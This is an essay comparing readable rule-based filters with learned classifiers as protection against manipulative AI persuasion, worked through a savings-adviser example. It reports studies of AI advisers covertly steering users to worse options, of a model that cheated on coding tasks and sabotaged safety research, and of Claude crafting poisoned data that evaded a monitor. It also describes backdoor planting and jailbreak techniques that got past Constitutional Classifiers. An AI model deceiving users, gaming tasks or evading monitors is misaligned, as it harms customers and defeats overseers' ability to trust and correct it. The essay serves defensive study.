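# Readable rules versus learned classifiers as protection against AI persuasion

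## What a persuasion filter is and the two ways to build one

A persuasion filter is software that sits between an AI system that tries to persuade and the person it addresses. It receives each message before the person does and can block it, attach a warning, change the wording or limit how much gets through. Spam filters are the obvious predecessor, but the sender is now a language model, which can keep up a long conversation and, as *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) points out, adjust its approach in real time to what the person has just said.

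Engineers can build such a filter in two ways. A rule-based filter applies tests that people wrote and always gives the same message the same verdict. A learned classifier is a model that engineers train on example messages to score new ones. Its criteria lie in numerical weights rather than in written tests.

To see the difference, suppose a customer has £10,000 to put away for five years and asks an AI financial adviser where to put it. A steady account pays 4% a year. A bonus account pays 5% a year for the first six months and 1% a year after that. Over five years, the steady account would grow to about £12,170 and the bonus account to about £10,720. The company behind the adviser earns more from the bonus account and has secretly instructed the adviser to sell it. The customer has installed a persuasion filter.

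Researchers have already tested similar cases. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) had an AI broker discuss three simulated funds with people who wanted the highest return, while a hidden instruction told the broker to push a worse fund with a high fee. A second model monitored the conversation and could privately warn the customer, but it couldn't block anything. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a trial with 233 people in which some of the AI agents covertly steered users away from the one good option out of four. AI advice can also influence investment choices when the AI has no hidden goal. In an experiment with 400 South Korean pension savers, *Do People Follow AI Advice?* by Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that about 37% of the difference between an aggressive and a conservative AI recommendation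 carried over into people's final hypothetical portfolios.

The savings adviser might send either of two messages. The first reads: "The 5% offer closes at midnight and I can only hold your place for ten minutes. Shall I open the account?" No such deadline exists. The second reads: "The bonus account pays 5%, a full point more than the steady account. It has no monthly fee, and the same deposit guarantee covers both." Everything in the second message is true, but it leaves out the fall to 1%.

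### Persuasion and manipulation

*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as deceiving them instead. El-Sayed and colleagues define both as AI output that is likely to shape, reinforce or change what someone believes, prefers or does. In their definitions, rationally persuasive output provides relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, while manipulative output exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making.

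Almost anyone would call the midnight deadline manipulation. The message with the selected facts is harder to classify. In the Google DeepMind post *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) contrasts a model that improves someone's health decision by supplying facts with one that damages it by using fear. The savings message supplies facts but damages the decision, so it fits neither case. El-Sayed and colleagues list cherry-picking as a mechanism of AI persuasion, in a group they rate as less risky than outright deception. They also concede that the line between persuasion and manipulation is "hard to sustain in practice", giving the example of a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits while shaming the client's body.

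Philosophers have not agreed on what manipulation is either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, last revised March 2026) sorts most theories into three families. In the first, manipulation bypasses reason, for instance by staying hidden from the person it works on. This fits subliminal tricks well, but not nagging and guilt trips, which are hard to miss and which most people still call manipulative. The second treats manipulation as trickery that puts someone into a faulty state of mind, but nagging need not trick anyone. The third treats it as pressure that falls short of coercion, which covers nagging but not quiet misdirection. Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure covers the examples but does not explain what the two have in common.

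These theories classify the adviser's messages differently. The false deadline counts as both trickery and pressure. The selected facts exert no pressure, so only a trickery theory can cover them, and only if it is broad. Robert Noggle's 1996 version is probably broad enough, because on that view attention can be faulty, as beliefs can, when a person gives too much of it to something less relevant to the choice. A customer who looks at the 5% and not at the 1% behind it fits this description.

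*Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (Breakey, 2023) describes the case closest to the selected-facts message. In what Breakey calls "rational manipulation", a persuader argues honestly for something they believe but deliberately withholds a true fact because the listener might count it against the conclusion. The savings adviser fails one of the conditions because it has no sincere belief in the bonus account, but Breakey says explicitly that an argument can miss a condition and still be wrong. Breakey also exempts open partisans, which is more awkward for a filter. Everyone expects a salesperson to present one side, so a customer who knows they are dealing with one can look for the other side elsewhere. The same sentence about the 5% rate could therefore be ordinary selling from a "sales assistant" and manipulation from an "independent adviser".

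European law also takes account of facts outside the message. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines on the practices that the EU's AI Act prohibits allow "lawful persuasion", which the law blog Privacy World (2025) summarises as persuasion that is transparent and respects individual autonomy. The Act's ban on exploiting vulnerable people applies only where significant harm is reasonably likely. The Commission gives the example of an algorithm that aims advertisements for predatory financial products at people in dire financial straits in low-income postcodes. This is wrong largely because of who receives the advertisement, which nobody could tell from its text.

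A filter that receives only the adviser's words lacks much of the information that determines whether they are manipulative: the terms of the account, who earns what from it, and what the customer thinks the adviser is for. It can check for signs of manipulation, but how reliable those signs are has to be tested.

### Two messages, two filters

Suppose the customer's filter consists of three rules:

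1. Flag any message that contains "last chance", "act now", "hold your place" or "closes at".
2. Flag any message that names a deadline less than 48 hours away.
3. Flag any message in which "guaranteed" stands within five words of "return" or "profit".

The adviser's false deadline triggers rules 1 and 2, and the customer can see why. The selected facts trigger no rules, so the filter lets them through. An honest reminder that the tax year ends tomorrow would also trigger rule 2, because the rule detects a deadline but cannot check whether it is real.

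A fourth rule could catch the selected facts by flagging any message that includes an interest rate but not how long the rate lasts. But somebody has to think of that rule, and then of another to catch an adviser that doesn't mention a withdrawal penalty.

All four rules form a blocklist, which passes everything except what is on the list, including anything its writers failed to foresee. An allowlist passes only what is on the list, so it blocks anything unforeseen. Here it might pass only messages that fill in a fixed form with the account's name, its rate, how long the rate lasts, the fees and the penalties. That would block both of the adviser's messages, but also a useful paragraph from an honest adviser on why someone who plans to buy a house next year should keep their savings easy to withdraw.

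To build a learned classifier, engineers collect messages, have people label each one as manipulative or not, and adjust a model's weights until its scores match the labels. El-Sayed and colleagues put the number of labelled examples for such methods at roughly 100 to 10,000. The finished classifier gives each new message a score, for example between 0 and 1, and flags those that score above a threshold the engineers choose. Suppose the false deadline scores 0.95 and the selected facts 0.30. A threshold of 0.5 would flag the false deadline but not the selected facts, as the three rules did. The classifier would also have a fair chance of flagging "I really wouldn't sleep on this one", which contains no listed phrase and no deadline. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 would flag the selected facts too, along with every honest message that scores above 0.25.

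Whether the classifier scores the selected facts 0.30 or 0.80 depends on what the labellers saw. People who read only the message would find little to object to. If they also saw the account's terms, they might well mark the message as manipulative, but the classifier could use those labels properly only if it also received the terms with every new message.

Engineers can also give a language model a policy written in ordinary language and ask it to judge messages against that policy. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, did this with definitions of eight manipulative cues, or recognisable tactics. These include appeals to fear and guilt, false promises, and false urgency or scarcity, which covers the midnight deadline. Selective presentation of true facts is not among them. People wrote the policy, but the model's weights determine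 how it applies to a given message, so this kind of filter belongs with the learned classifiers.

### Counting the mistakes

Recall and precision measure how well either kind of filter performs. Recall is the share of manipulative messages that the filter flags, and precision is the share of flagged messages that are manipulative. A filter that flags everything has perfect recall but poor precision, while one that flags only a few blatant lies has perfect precision but poor recall.

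On a validation set of clear cases, the model judge that Akbulut and colleagues built reached a precision of 0.928, a recall of 0.938 and an accuracy of 0.948. On a set with many borderline cases, where laypeople supplied the reference labels, its precision was 0.699. If the three clear-case figures were calculated from the same verdicts, they imply that about 39% of the examples contained the cue the judge was checking for, and that it wrongly flagged about 4.6% of the rest. That 39% is a higher share of manipulative messages than most customers will receive.

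These numbers are invented, but not far from that judge's performance. Suppose a filter handles 10,000 messages, of which 100 (1%) are manipulative. Its recall is 90%, so it flags 90 of them. Its false-alarm rate, the share of honest messages it wrongly flags, is 5%, so it also flags 495 of the 9,900 honest messages. The customer sees 585 flags, and only 90 are correct, so the filter's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is about 15%.

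In general, if *p* is the share of messages that are manipulative, *r* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When *p* is small, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. In this example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.9% for half the flags to be right.

The same filter looks far better when manipulation is common. Akbulut and colleagues found at least one cue in 8.8% of a model's replies when its instructions gave it a covert goal without mentioning manipulation, and in 30.3% when the instructions told it to use manipulative cues. Those conversations were about public policy, but the two rates can stand in for a bad adviser:

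| Share of messages that are manipulative | Rightly flagged, per 10,000 | Wrongly flagged, per 10,000 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (invented) | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 8.8% | 792 | 456 | 63% |
| 30.3% | 2,727 | 349 | 89% |

This suggests counting flags by sender. Over 20 messages, an honest adviser would get one false flag on average, while an adviser at the 30.3% rate would get about six. The count is less useful when a filter keeps making the same mistake, as rule 2 would with an honest adviser who specialises in tax deadlines. It also doesn't help against an adviser that needs only one well-chosen omission.

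None of this arithmetic favours rules over classifiers or the reverse. It applies to anything that raises flags.

### Three meanings of "auditable"

The usual argument for rules is that people can audit them. Auditing covers three separate checks: whether people can read the criteria, predict the verdicts, and confirm that the running system is the one they examined.

A filter can pass one check and fail the others. For example, anyone can read a written policy that tells a model to flag messages which exploit the customer's fears, but they may not be able to predict what the model will flag. Even people given the same written definitions do not reliably agree. Akbulut and colleagues had experts label a small sample of the difficult messages, then measured agreement using Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Alpha was 0.15 between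 the experts and the model judge, and −0.046 between the experts and laypeople.

Verdicts can also be hard to predict because many language models choose their words partly at random. In the simulations by Wachowiak and colleagues, the models ran with this randomness switched on, so the same conversation could produce a warning on one run and none on the next. Engineers can remove most of this variation by fixing the settings. A classifier with fixed weights and a fixed threshold is then about as repeatable as a rule, but a person still may not be able to predict its verdicts.

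Whether an auditor can confirm which filter is running depends more on how the filter is deployed than on how it is designed. A company can publish good rules on its website and run something else on its servers. An auditor can take a cryptographic fingerprint of a classifier's weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and later check that the same weights are still in use without understanding them. Readable rules have an advantage in the first check, and in the second if there are few of them, but not in this third one. A filter is fully auditable only if it passes all three.

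People who accept all of this can still disagree about what to install. Defenders of readable rules hold that a customer should not trust one opaque system to guard against another. They would accept missing some manipulation in exchange for a filter that people can check and that has no goals of its own. Defenders of learned classifiers reply that manipulation takes more forms than anyone can list, so a filter trained on examples will protect people better even if nobody can fully explain what it does. Others would stop judging messages altogether and use exact rules only for channel limits, such as limits on message length, frequency, senders and format.

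## The case for rules that people can read

When the customer's filter flags the savings adviser's false deadline, the customer can see which rules the message triggered. Supporters of readable rules cite this advantage first. They also argue that a rule list shares no goals or training with the persuader, that no message can persuade it, and that engineers can reproduce its mistakes and fix them one at a time. Someone could accept one of these arguments and reject the rest.

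### Tracing and contesting a verdict

If an honest adviser's reminder about the end of the tax year triggers rule 2, the adviser can read the rule, point out that this deadline is real and ask for an exception. The filter's maintainer may refuse, but both sides know which rule they are arguing about.

Even when a list of rules is long, a single rule can fully explain a decision. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of a lender that refuses anyone who meets at least one condition on a list, such as a recent missed payment combined with a high share of accounts in arrears. Even if the list had hundreds of conditions, that one would be a complete reason for refusing an applicant who met it. A filter that flags a message whenever any rule matches works the same way, although checking the whole list gets harder as it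 grows.

A learned classifier gives the adviser only a score. Engineers can train a second, simpler model to imitate the classifier and offer that model's reasoning as an explanation. Rudin thinks this is likely to make matters worse. If the second model matched the classifier on every message, nobody would need the classifier. So the two must differ somewhere, and if they agree 90% of the time, the adviser can't tell whether a given message is among the other 10%. Even where they agree, the second model may be using different features.

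### Readable models and accuracy

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, rejects the usual defence of black boxes, which are models that are secret or too complicated for anyone to understand. She calls it a myth that they must be more accurate than models people can read. Her main example is COMPAS, a secret commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs, but a list of three rules had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. Using fewer inputs also reduces the chance of a typing error. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

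Rudin also hypothesises that simple models often match complex ones because a finite set of data usually allows many models that work differently but are about equally accurate, and if there are enough of them, at least one is probably readable. She proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law should forbid black boxes wherever a readable model performs as well. A weaker version would only require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate readable models are. Under this version, the supplier of a learned persuasion filter would have to publish the precision and recall of a good rule list next to the filter's own figures, which seems a modest requirement.

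COMPAS also complicates the choice between rules and classifiers. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin thinks people could understand it if its owner published it. A learning algorithm produced the three-rule list. Her argument therefore supports criteria that people can read, whatever their source, and does not support a secret rule list.

Most of Rudin's evidence comes from structured data, such as arrest records and credit files. Each column in this data already means something, for example age or number of missed payments, but a persuasive message has no such columns. She makes her claim about accuracy mainly for structured data, and accepts that the choice of algorithm matters more for images and speech.

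Two of her examples do extend to text and images. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the records included free-text repair tickets, yet the most accurate models were still short and readable. For bird photographs, researchers built neural networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures, such as a typical sparrow's head. These were roughly as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on. But the New York team first had to turn its messy records into meaningful features, and the bird networks learned from examples what counts as similar.

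A persuasion filter runs into the same difficulty. The rule "Flag any message that gives a rate but not how long it lasts" is easy to apply to a spreadsheet with a column for each. In a conversation, the filter has to determine from the wording whether the adviser has said how long the rate lasts. Keyword tests will often get this wrong, and using a language model instead would make part of the filter unreadable again. Rudin's work is a good reason to build the rule list first and measure it against a classifier, but only weak evidence that the two would perform equally well on free text.

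*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) adds that the field developed around low-stakes decisions such as handwriting recognition and online advertising, whereas in high-stakes decisions even one false negative or false positive could be too many. That standard is as hard to meet for rules that let the selected facts through as it is for classifiers.

### Repairing one mistake at a time

Suppose engineers want to stop rule 2 from flagging the honest tax reminder. They run the message through the filter again and get the same verdict, so they know they have found the fault. They add an exception for the end of the tax year, rerun the filter on every stored message, and list the verdicts that changed. Some changes may be unwelcome, since a dishonest adviser can also mention the tax year, but the engineers can see them and decide whether to accept them.

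Adding a rule is even more predictable. The filter flags any message that matches at least one of its three rules, so a fourth rule can change the verdict only on messages that it matches and the first three don't. This guarantee doesn't hold if one rule can switch off another.

Engineers usually repair a classifier by training it on more examples, which adjusts weights that also affect its other verdicts. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues found an extreme case of training that affected unrelated behavior. After they further trained the language model GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user, it gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to code. A routine correction to a persuasion filter is unlikely to have such a dramatic effect. Engineers can also rerun stored messages through a retrained classifier, just as they can with rules, but they have no guarantee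 about how it will judge messages they haven't stored.

### Influence, goals and shared training

A rule that looks for "closes at" gives the same result whatever else the message says, even if it argues that the rule should not apply. A language-model judge has to interpret the text, and the text can influence its verdict. *Eliciting and Analyzing Emergent Misalignment in State-of-the-Art Large Language Models* (Panpatil et al., 2025) documented this general weakness in conversations with leading models. A sender may still evade the rules by finding wording that none of them matches.

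A rule list also cannot favour anyone, whereas language models sometimes do. Qureshi, summarising an interview with the AI safety researcher Owain Evans, reports that Claude gave a lower probability of the AI investment bubble bursting when the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, Claude's maker, but not when the user mentioned Google or OpenAI. This is uncomfortably close to the savings case, because a filter built on such a model might be more lenient towards an adviser that recommends shares in the model's maker. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans describes a worse case, in which Anthropic trained a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks and then tried to sabotage safety research when researchers used it to help with that work.

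A learned filter may also share the persuader's blind spots if both are versions of the same model, and so may pass exactly the messages that the persuader tends to write. This is more a plausible guess than a finding. There is firmer evidence that traits can pass between related models through data that appears unrelated to those traits. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a model on lists of numbers, some of them written by a copy of the same model that had been told to answer only in German. The lists contained no German, yet the trained model began answering some ordinary questions in German.

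This kind of transfer happens during training and only between models that share a starting model. The danger arises when engineers train the filter on text that a related model wrote. The filter does not pick up an adviser's habits just by processing the adviser's messages.

Rules avoid these problems, but the people who write them have their own goals. If the company that sells the bonus account also writes the filter's rules, it can leave out the rule about how long a rate lasts, and a customer who reads every rule may not notice that one is missing.

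### Backdoors in a filter from an outside supplier

The supplier of a learned classifier can hide a backdoor in it, not just an omission. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that whoever trains a classifier can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find.

In their example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a loan classifier. The firm delivers an accurate one but keeps a secret key. For a fee, it then shows loan applicants how to change a few digits of the amount they request so that the bank's classifier approves the loan. A dishonest supplier of persuasion filters could sell a similar service to the company behind the savings adviser, which could then make small edits to its messages so that the filter never flags them.

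More exactly, an honest trainer produces a classifier *h* that gives each input *x* a verdict of 1 or −1. The dishonest trainer produces a different classifier, *h̃*, along with the key. Anyone who holds the key can turn any input *x* into a close neighbour *x′* for which

*h̃*(*x′*) = −*h̃*(*x*).

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell *h̃* from *h*. In computer science, an algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The theorem does not cover algorithms with unlimited computing time.

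*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) distinguishes two versions of the result by how much access the auditor has. In the black-box version, the auditor can only submit inputs and see the verdicts. The trainer can then plant a backdoor in any classifier, provided that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and digital signatures rest on the same assumption. The trainer adds a component that checks each input for a valid signature and overrides the classifier's verdict when it finds one. An auditor who cannot forge the signature has no practical way to find an input that triggers the backdoor.

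In the white-box version, the auditor also gets every weight and all the training data. The proofs cover only certain simple networks with one hidden layer. For one type of network, they assume that no efficient algorithm can solve certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). For a second type, they assume that no efficient algorithm can find a small group of fully connected points planted in a random graph. If these assumptions hold, the trainer can run the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and plant the backdoor by rigging only the random numbers that the algorithm starts from.

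Modern filters are much larger than these networks, and the white-box result also has weaknesses. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that in one of the 2022 constructions, someone without the key can efficiently do better than the key holder. They then planted much stronger backdoors in a class of deep networks whose first layer is random and fixed. These backdoors instead let the trainer find very different inputs that the network treats as nearly the same. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, extended the white-box guarantee to ordinary pre-trained image classifiers, again under a hardness assumption. Constructions for language models exist in theory, but Bogdanov and colleagues describe them as far from practical.

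For a text filter, the black-box version matters most at present, because it covers every kind of classifier and many customers will have only black-box access to a filter they buy. A customer who distrusts the supplier cannot rule out a backdoor by getting good results on test messages. A cryptographic fingerprint of the weights doesn't help either, because it only confirms that the supplier is still running the same classifier, including any backdoor. None of this is evidence that any supplier has planted one.

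There are partial remedies for backdoors. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the supplier could prove it ran the right training algorithm, using random numbers that the buyer provided or checked. This works best when the supplier provides only computing power, and is much harder when it also provides the expertise. Adding random noise to the inputs can disable a backdoor, but only if the backdoor relies on changes smaller than the noise. Some backdoors survive further training. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, showed that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it, but the method requires the correct labels to have a suitable mathematical structure. Labels for manipulation seem unlikely to have that structure, since experts and laypeople barely agree on them.

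A supplier cannot hide a key in three readable rules, as long as the buyer can confirm that the software runs only those rules.

### Tainted training data

An honest supplier may still train a filter on data that someone else has tampered with. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who can only tamper with data is in a weaker position than a dishonest supplier. If the secret trigger reaches the model only through the labels on poisoned examples, a defender can learn to recognise it with the same training procedure, using no more labelled examples than the attacker did. Kaneko tested this on four language models. When the trigger was simple enough to learn, the attacker's model recognised it with 86% to 94% accuracy and the defender's with 85% to 93%. When it was too complex to learn, both stayed at chance. However, the defender needs representative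 examples of the trigger and may have none.

Screening the data beforehand is not a safe substitute. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, told a Claude model to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned (behaving in ways its developers don't want) and get past a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production. Claude could practise against the monitor and, with enough attempts, it succeeded. The researchers deliberately set up the test to favour Claude, and the monitor is only one of Anthropic's defences.

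Checking each batch of data separately can fail too. In the German experiment by Clarke and colleagues, 5,000 tainted lists had no effect on their own. After the researchers mixed in 100,000 harmless lists, the model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt contained a particular name, and never when it didn't. They found the same pattern in a small image classifier, which is closer to a filter than a language model is. With harmless examples added, the classifier misread 60.5% of secretly marked digits as a 7, up from 9.8%.

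These experiments used small models and purpose-built data, and nobody has repeated them on a persuasion filter. Still, they suggest that a team that gathers examples of manipulation from the web, or has a language model write them, cannot establish that its classifier is clean by reading the examples one at a time. Hand-written rules avoid this problem because they have no training data. If an algorithm derives rules from tainted examples, people can at least read the rules before installing them.

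### Trustworthy rules that protect nobody

A filter whose only rule is to flag any message containing the word "zebra" would do nothing for the customer, even though anyone could trace its decisions and engineers could repair it in a minute. It would also have no goals and no room for a backdoor, and no message could persuade it to change a decision.

The three rules are better than that, but they still allow the message with the selected facts, and a customer who acts on it ends up about £1,450 poorer after five years. None of the four arguments is about how often this happens. Rudin could show that three rules predicted rearrest as well as COMPAS because there were records of who had been arrested again. To make the same case for a persuasion filter, its defenders would need records of which messages misled people and a count of how many of those the rules caught.

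## The case for classifiers that learn from examples

Two of the messages so far pass all three of the customer's rules: the one that mentions the 5% and leaves out the fall to 1%, and "I really wouldn't sleep on this one". Someone could write a new rule for each, but defenders of learned classifiers think there would always be another rule to write.

Researchers don't agree on how many manipulation tactics there are. Akbulut and colleagues used eight manipulative cues, while *CogManip* (2026), a test of how language models manipulate people over long conversations, uses 15 strategies. Each tactic can also be worded in many ways. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) looks for people who try to manipulate chatbots, and one of its hand-written patterns searches for a claimed profession followed by a request. It matches "I'm a nurse, so tell me" but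 not "I'm a dentist, so tell me", because its list of professions doesn't include dentists. It also matches "I'm a nurse, please explain this dosage" when a real nurse writes it.

A classifier can instead learn what many urgent sales messages have in common and recognise it in a new one, much as Paul Graham's statistical filter did with spam. *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues, 2026) says that early persuasion detectors lacked robustness and struggled with strategies that run through a whole discussion. Those detectors combined features such as word choice and grammar with either rules or simple classifiers, so their weaknesses are evidence against simple classifiers as well as rules.

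Retraining can also be faster than writing rules, though a rule is usually quicker for a single known phrase. Suppose the adviser starts telling stories about clients who waited and regretted it. People writing rules would have to guess hundreds of wordings, whereas a language model can write thousands of variants for engineers to train the classifier on. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that this approach let the researchers adapt their filters quickly when they noticed a weakness, without collecting data by hand.

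### From a written policy to a filter

Sharma and colleagues work at Anthropic, and their classifiers protect its Claude models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give harmful help it would normally refuse. The classifiers target information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Engineers build them in five steps:

1. People write a policy, which Anthropic calls a constitution, listing the kinds of content to block and to allow. The published example blocks help with making chemical weapons and allows school chemistry, cooking and household cleaning.
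2. A language model trained to be helpful but not to refuse writes requests that cover these categories, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any accidental refusals.
3. Software multiplies the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. The meaning stays the same, so the labels still apply.
4. Engineers train two language models on the results, plus a pool of ordinary harmless material. One model screens requests and the other screens answers.
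5. Engineers choose the thresholds that catch the most jailbreaks while keeping false alarms below a set limit.

The answer classifier has to work while the answer is still appearing on the user's screen. After each token (a word or part of a word), it estimates

p(*y* = 1 | *t*₁, …, *t*ₖ),

the probability that the full answer will be harmful, given its first *k* tokens. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the system cuts the answer off. In a check of 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, the cut came too late about 1.2% of the time.

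Adding training examples generated from the list of allowed content made the classifiers over 40% more robust. This is probably because a classifier that has seen little harmless text resembling harmful text gives such text high scores, so engineers have to raise the threshold to avoid false alarms, and more harmful content gets through. A persuasion filter built this way would need plenty of honest sales pitches in its training data.

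### How the classifiers performed

Anthropic first invited outsiders to attack a prototype. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it, and none found a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would make it useless as a product.

A revised version was much more practical. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a test with 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts, which succeeded 86% of the time against Claude alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, an increase that was not statistically significant. Computing costs rose by 23.7%.

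The best evidence that the classifiers generalise is that the guarded system blocked over 95% of 5,681 jailbreak attempts built with techniques that Sharma and colleagues had kept out of the training data. This evidence is slightly weakened because only the requests were of a new kind, and the answers they drew out may have resembled the second classifier's training examples. In a public demonstration soon afterwards, one team found a universal jailbreak within a week.

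Further testing revealed two general weaknesses. Attackers could scatter a request among harmless material, or have the model disguise its answer so that it looked innocent to a classifier that couldn't see the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that such disguises also made the guarded model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. It scored 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another, while random guessing would give about 25%. In the same way, a message can lose some of its effect when someone rewrites it to pass a filter. The gap between the two attacks is a bad sign for defenders, since it suggests that attackers could find disguises that weaken the model less.

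The January 2026 version replaces the two separate classifiers with a system that reads the question and answer together, which makes many disguises easier to spot. Running a large classifier on all traffic takes a lot of compute, so a probe screens everything first. The probe takes the numbers that Claude already computes internally as it writes and adds them up using learned weights, which requires almost no extra compute. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, which reads both sides of the exchange, and the system combines the two scores with nearly equal weight.

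Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in more than 1,700 hours and about 198,000 attempts. An attack counted as high-risk if it got more than five of eight forbidden questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. At the older design's rate, testers would have found about four, so the new system is probably better, but luck could explain some of the difference.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that its classifiers add about 1% to the computation required and refuse 0.05% of harmless queries, so few users would notice them. The paper gives that refusal rate as 87% lower than the first version's, which is a rather generous comparison. When Cunningham and colleagues ran their own implementation of the older design, it refused 0.073% of production traffic, which would make the improvement about a third.

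Determined attackers can still get past learned classifiers. In February 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that an automated method had found universal jailbreaks against both Constitutional Classifiers and the input classifier for OpenAI's GPT-5. According to Computer Weekly, the institute had found a way around every system it tested, though the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models.

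### Models that read the policy as they judge

A Constitutional Classifier learns the policy mainly through examples. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents a more direct method, using models that anyone can download. They take a written policy and a piece of content, then return a verdict with written reasoning. People can change what the filter looks for by editing the policy, without retraining the model.

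Keyword tests often misapply the savings example's fourth rule, about how long a rate lasts. A language model seems well suited to this rule because it can recognize "until your first summer with us" as a time limit. People could keep the readable rule and use the model to interpret the wording.

Getting the model to apply the policy reliably is difficult. In an internal test, OpenAI gave its models several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it was right on all of them. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the 120b model scored 46.3%, slightly above the 43.2% scored by a much larger GPT-5 model. OpenAI also says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can do better, and that reading a policy for every message is slow and takes a lot of computing power. In some launches,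 reasoning about safety has used up to 16% of its total computing power.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, ran a broader test with 1,000 conversations and 3,000 policies. Each model had to name exactly the rules that a conversation broke. The simplest policies had about 16 independent rules. Harder ones added exceptions and conditions, and the hardest expressed everything in invented concepts that the model had to learn from the policy.

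| Share of cases with every broken rule named and no others | Independent rules | With exceptions and conditions | With invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

These scores make the models look worse than they are. If errors on different rules were independent, a model that judged each rule correctly 96% of the time would get all 16 right in only about 52% of cases. Some apparent errors may also be mistakes in the reference labels, which other language models produced and human experts only spot-checked. The lesson for a persuasion filter is to keep the policy short, avoid exceptions and ask about one rule at a time.

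Language models share one common error with keyword rules. Zhang and colleagues found that models often reacted to a phrase without checking who was making the claim or whether the speaker was rejecting it. An honest adviser might write, "Ignore anyone who says this offer closes at midnight." The customer's first rule would flag that message because it contains "closes at", and a language model might too.

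### Scoring one tactic at a time

Labruna and colleagues ask a language model to assess a message separately for six persuasion strategies: attacks on reputation, distraction, manipulative wording, simplification, justification and calls to act. For each strategy, the model writes a short analysis and then gives a score from 1 to 10. The simple version of their system averages the six scores. The other version gives a small neural network the scores and their average, variance and entropy (a measure of how evenly they are spread), and the network learns how to weight these inputs.

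Separate scores would be more useful to the savings customer than a single number. A warning could show that a message scored 9 for manipulative wording and 2 for distraction, and the customer could decide what to make of it. But the network that combines the scores is another learned model, and the scores depend on a language model's judgement. Labruna and colleagues also built the system for a different purpose, to predict which arguments change people's minds. One of their six strategies is giving reasons for a claim, so an honest adviser who explains a recommendation well should score highly on it.

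*AI Watchdog* (2026) comes closer to what the customer needs because it defines each manipulative pattern in writing. It defines brand bias as an obvious imbalance, such as several sentences about one option and only a single sentence about the other, or clearly warmer adjectives for one of them. The selected-facts message might well meet this definition, since it mentions the steady account only to make the bonus account look better. But an adviser could write two equally cheerful sentences about each account and still leave out the fall to 1%. An honest adviser who explains at length why the steady account is better could trigger the warning.

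### What people can and cannot audit

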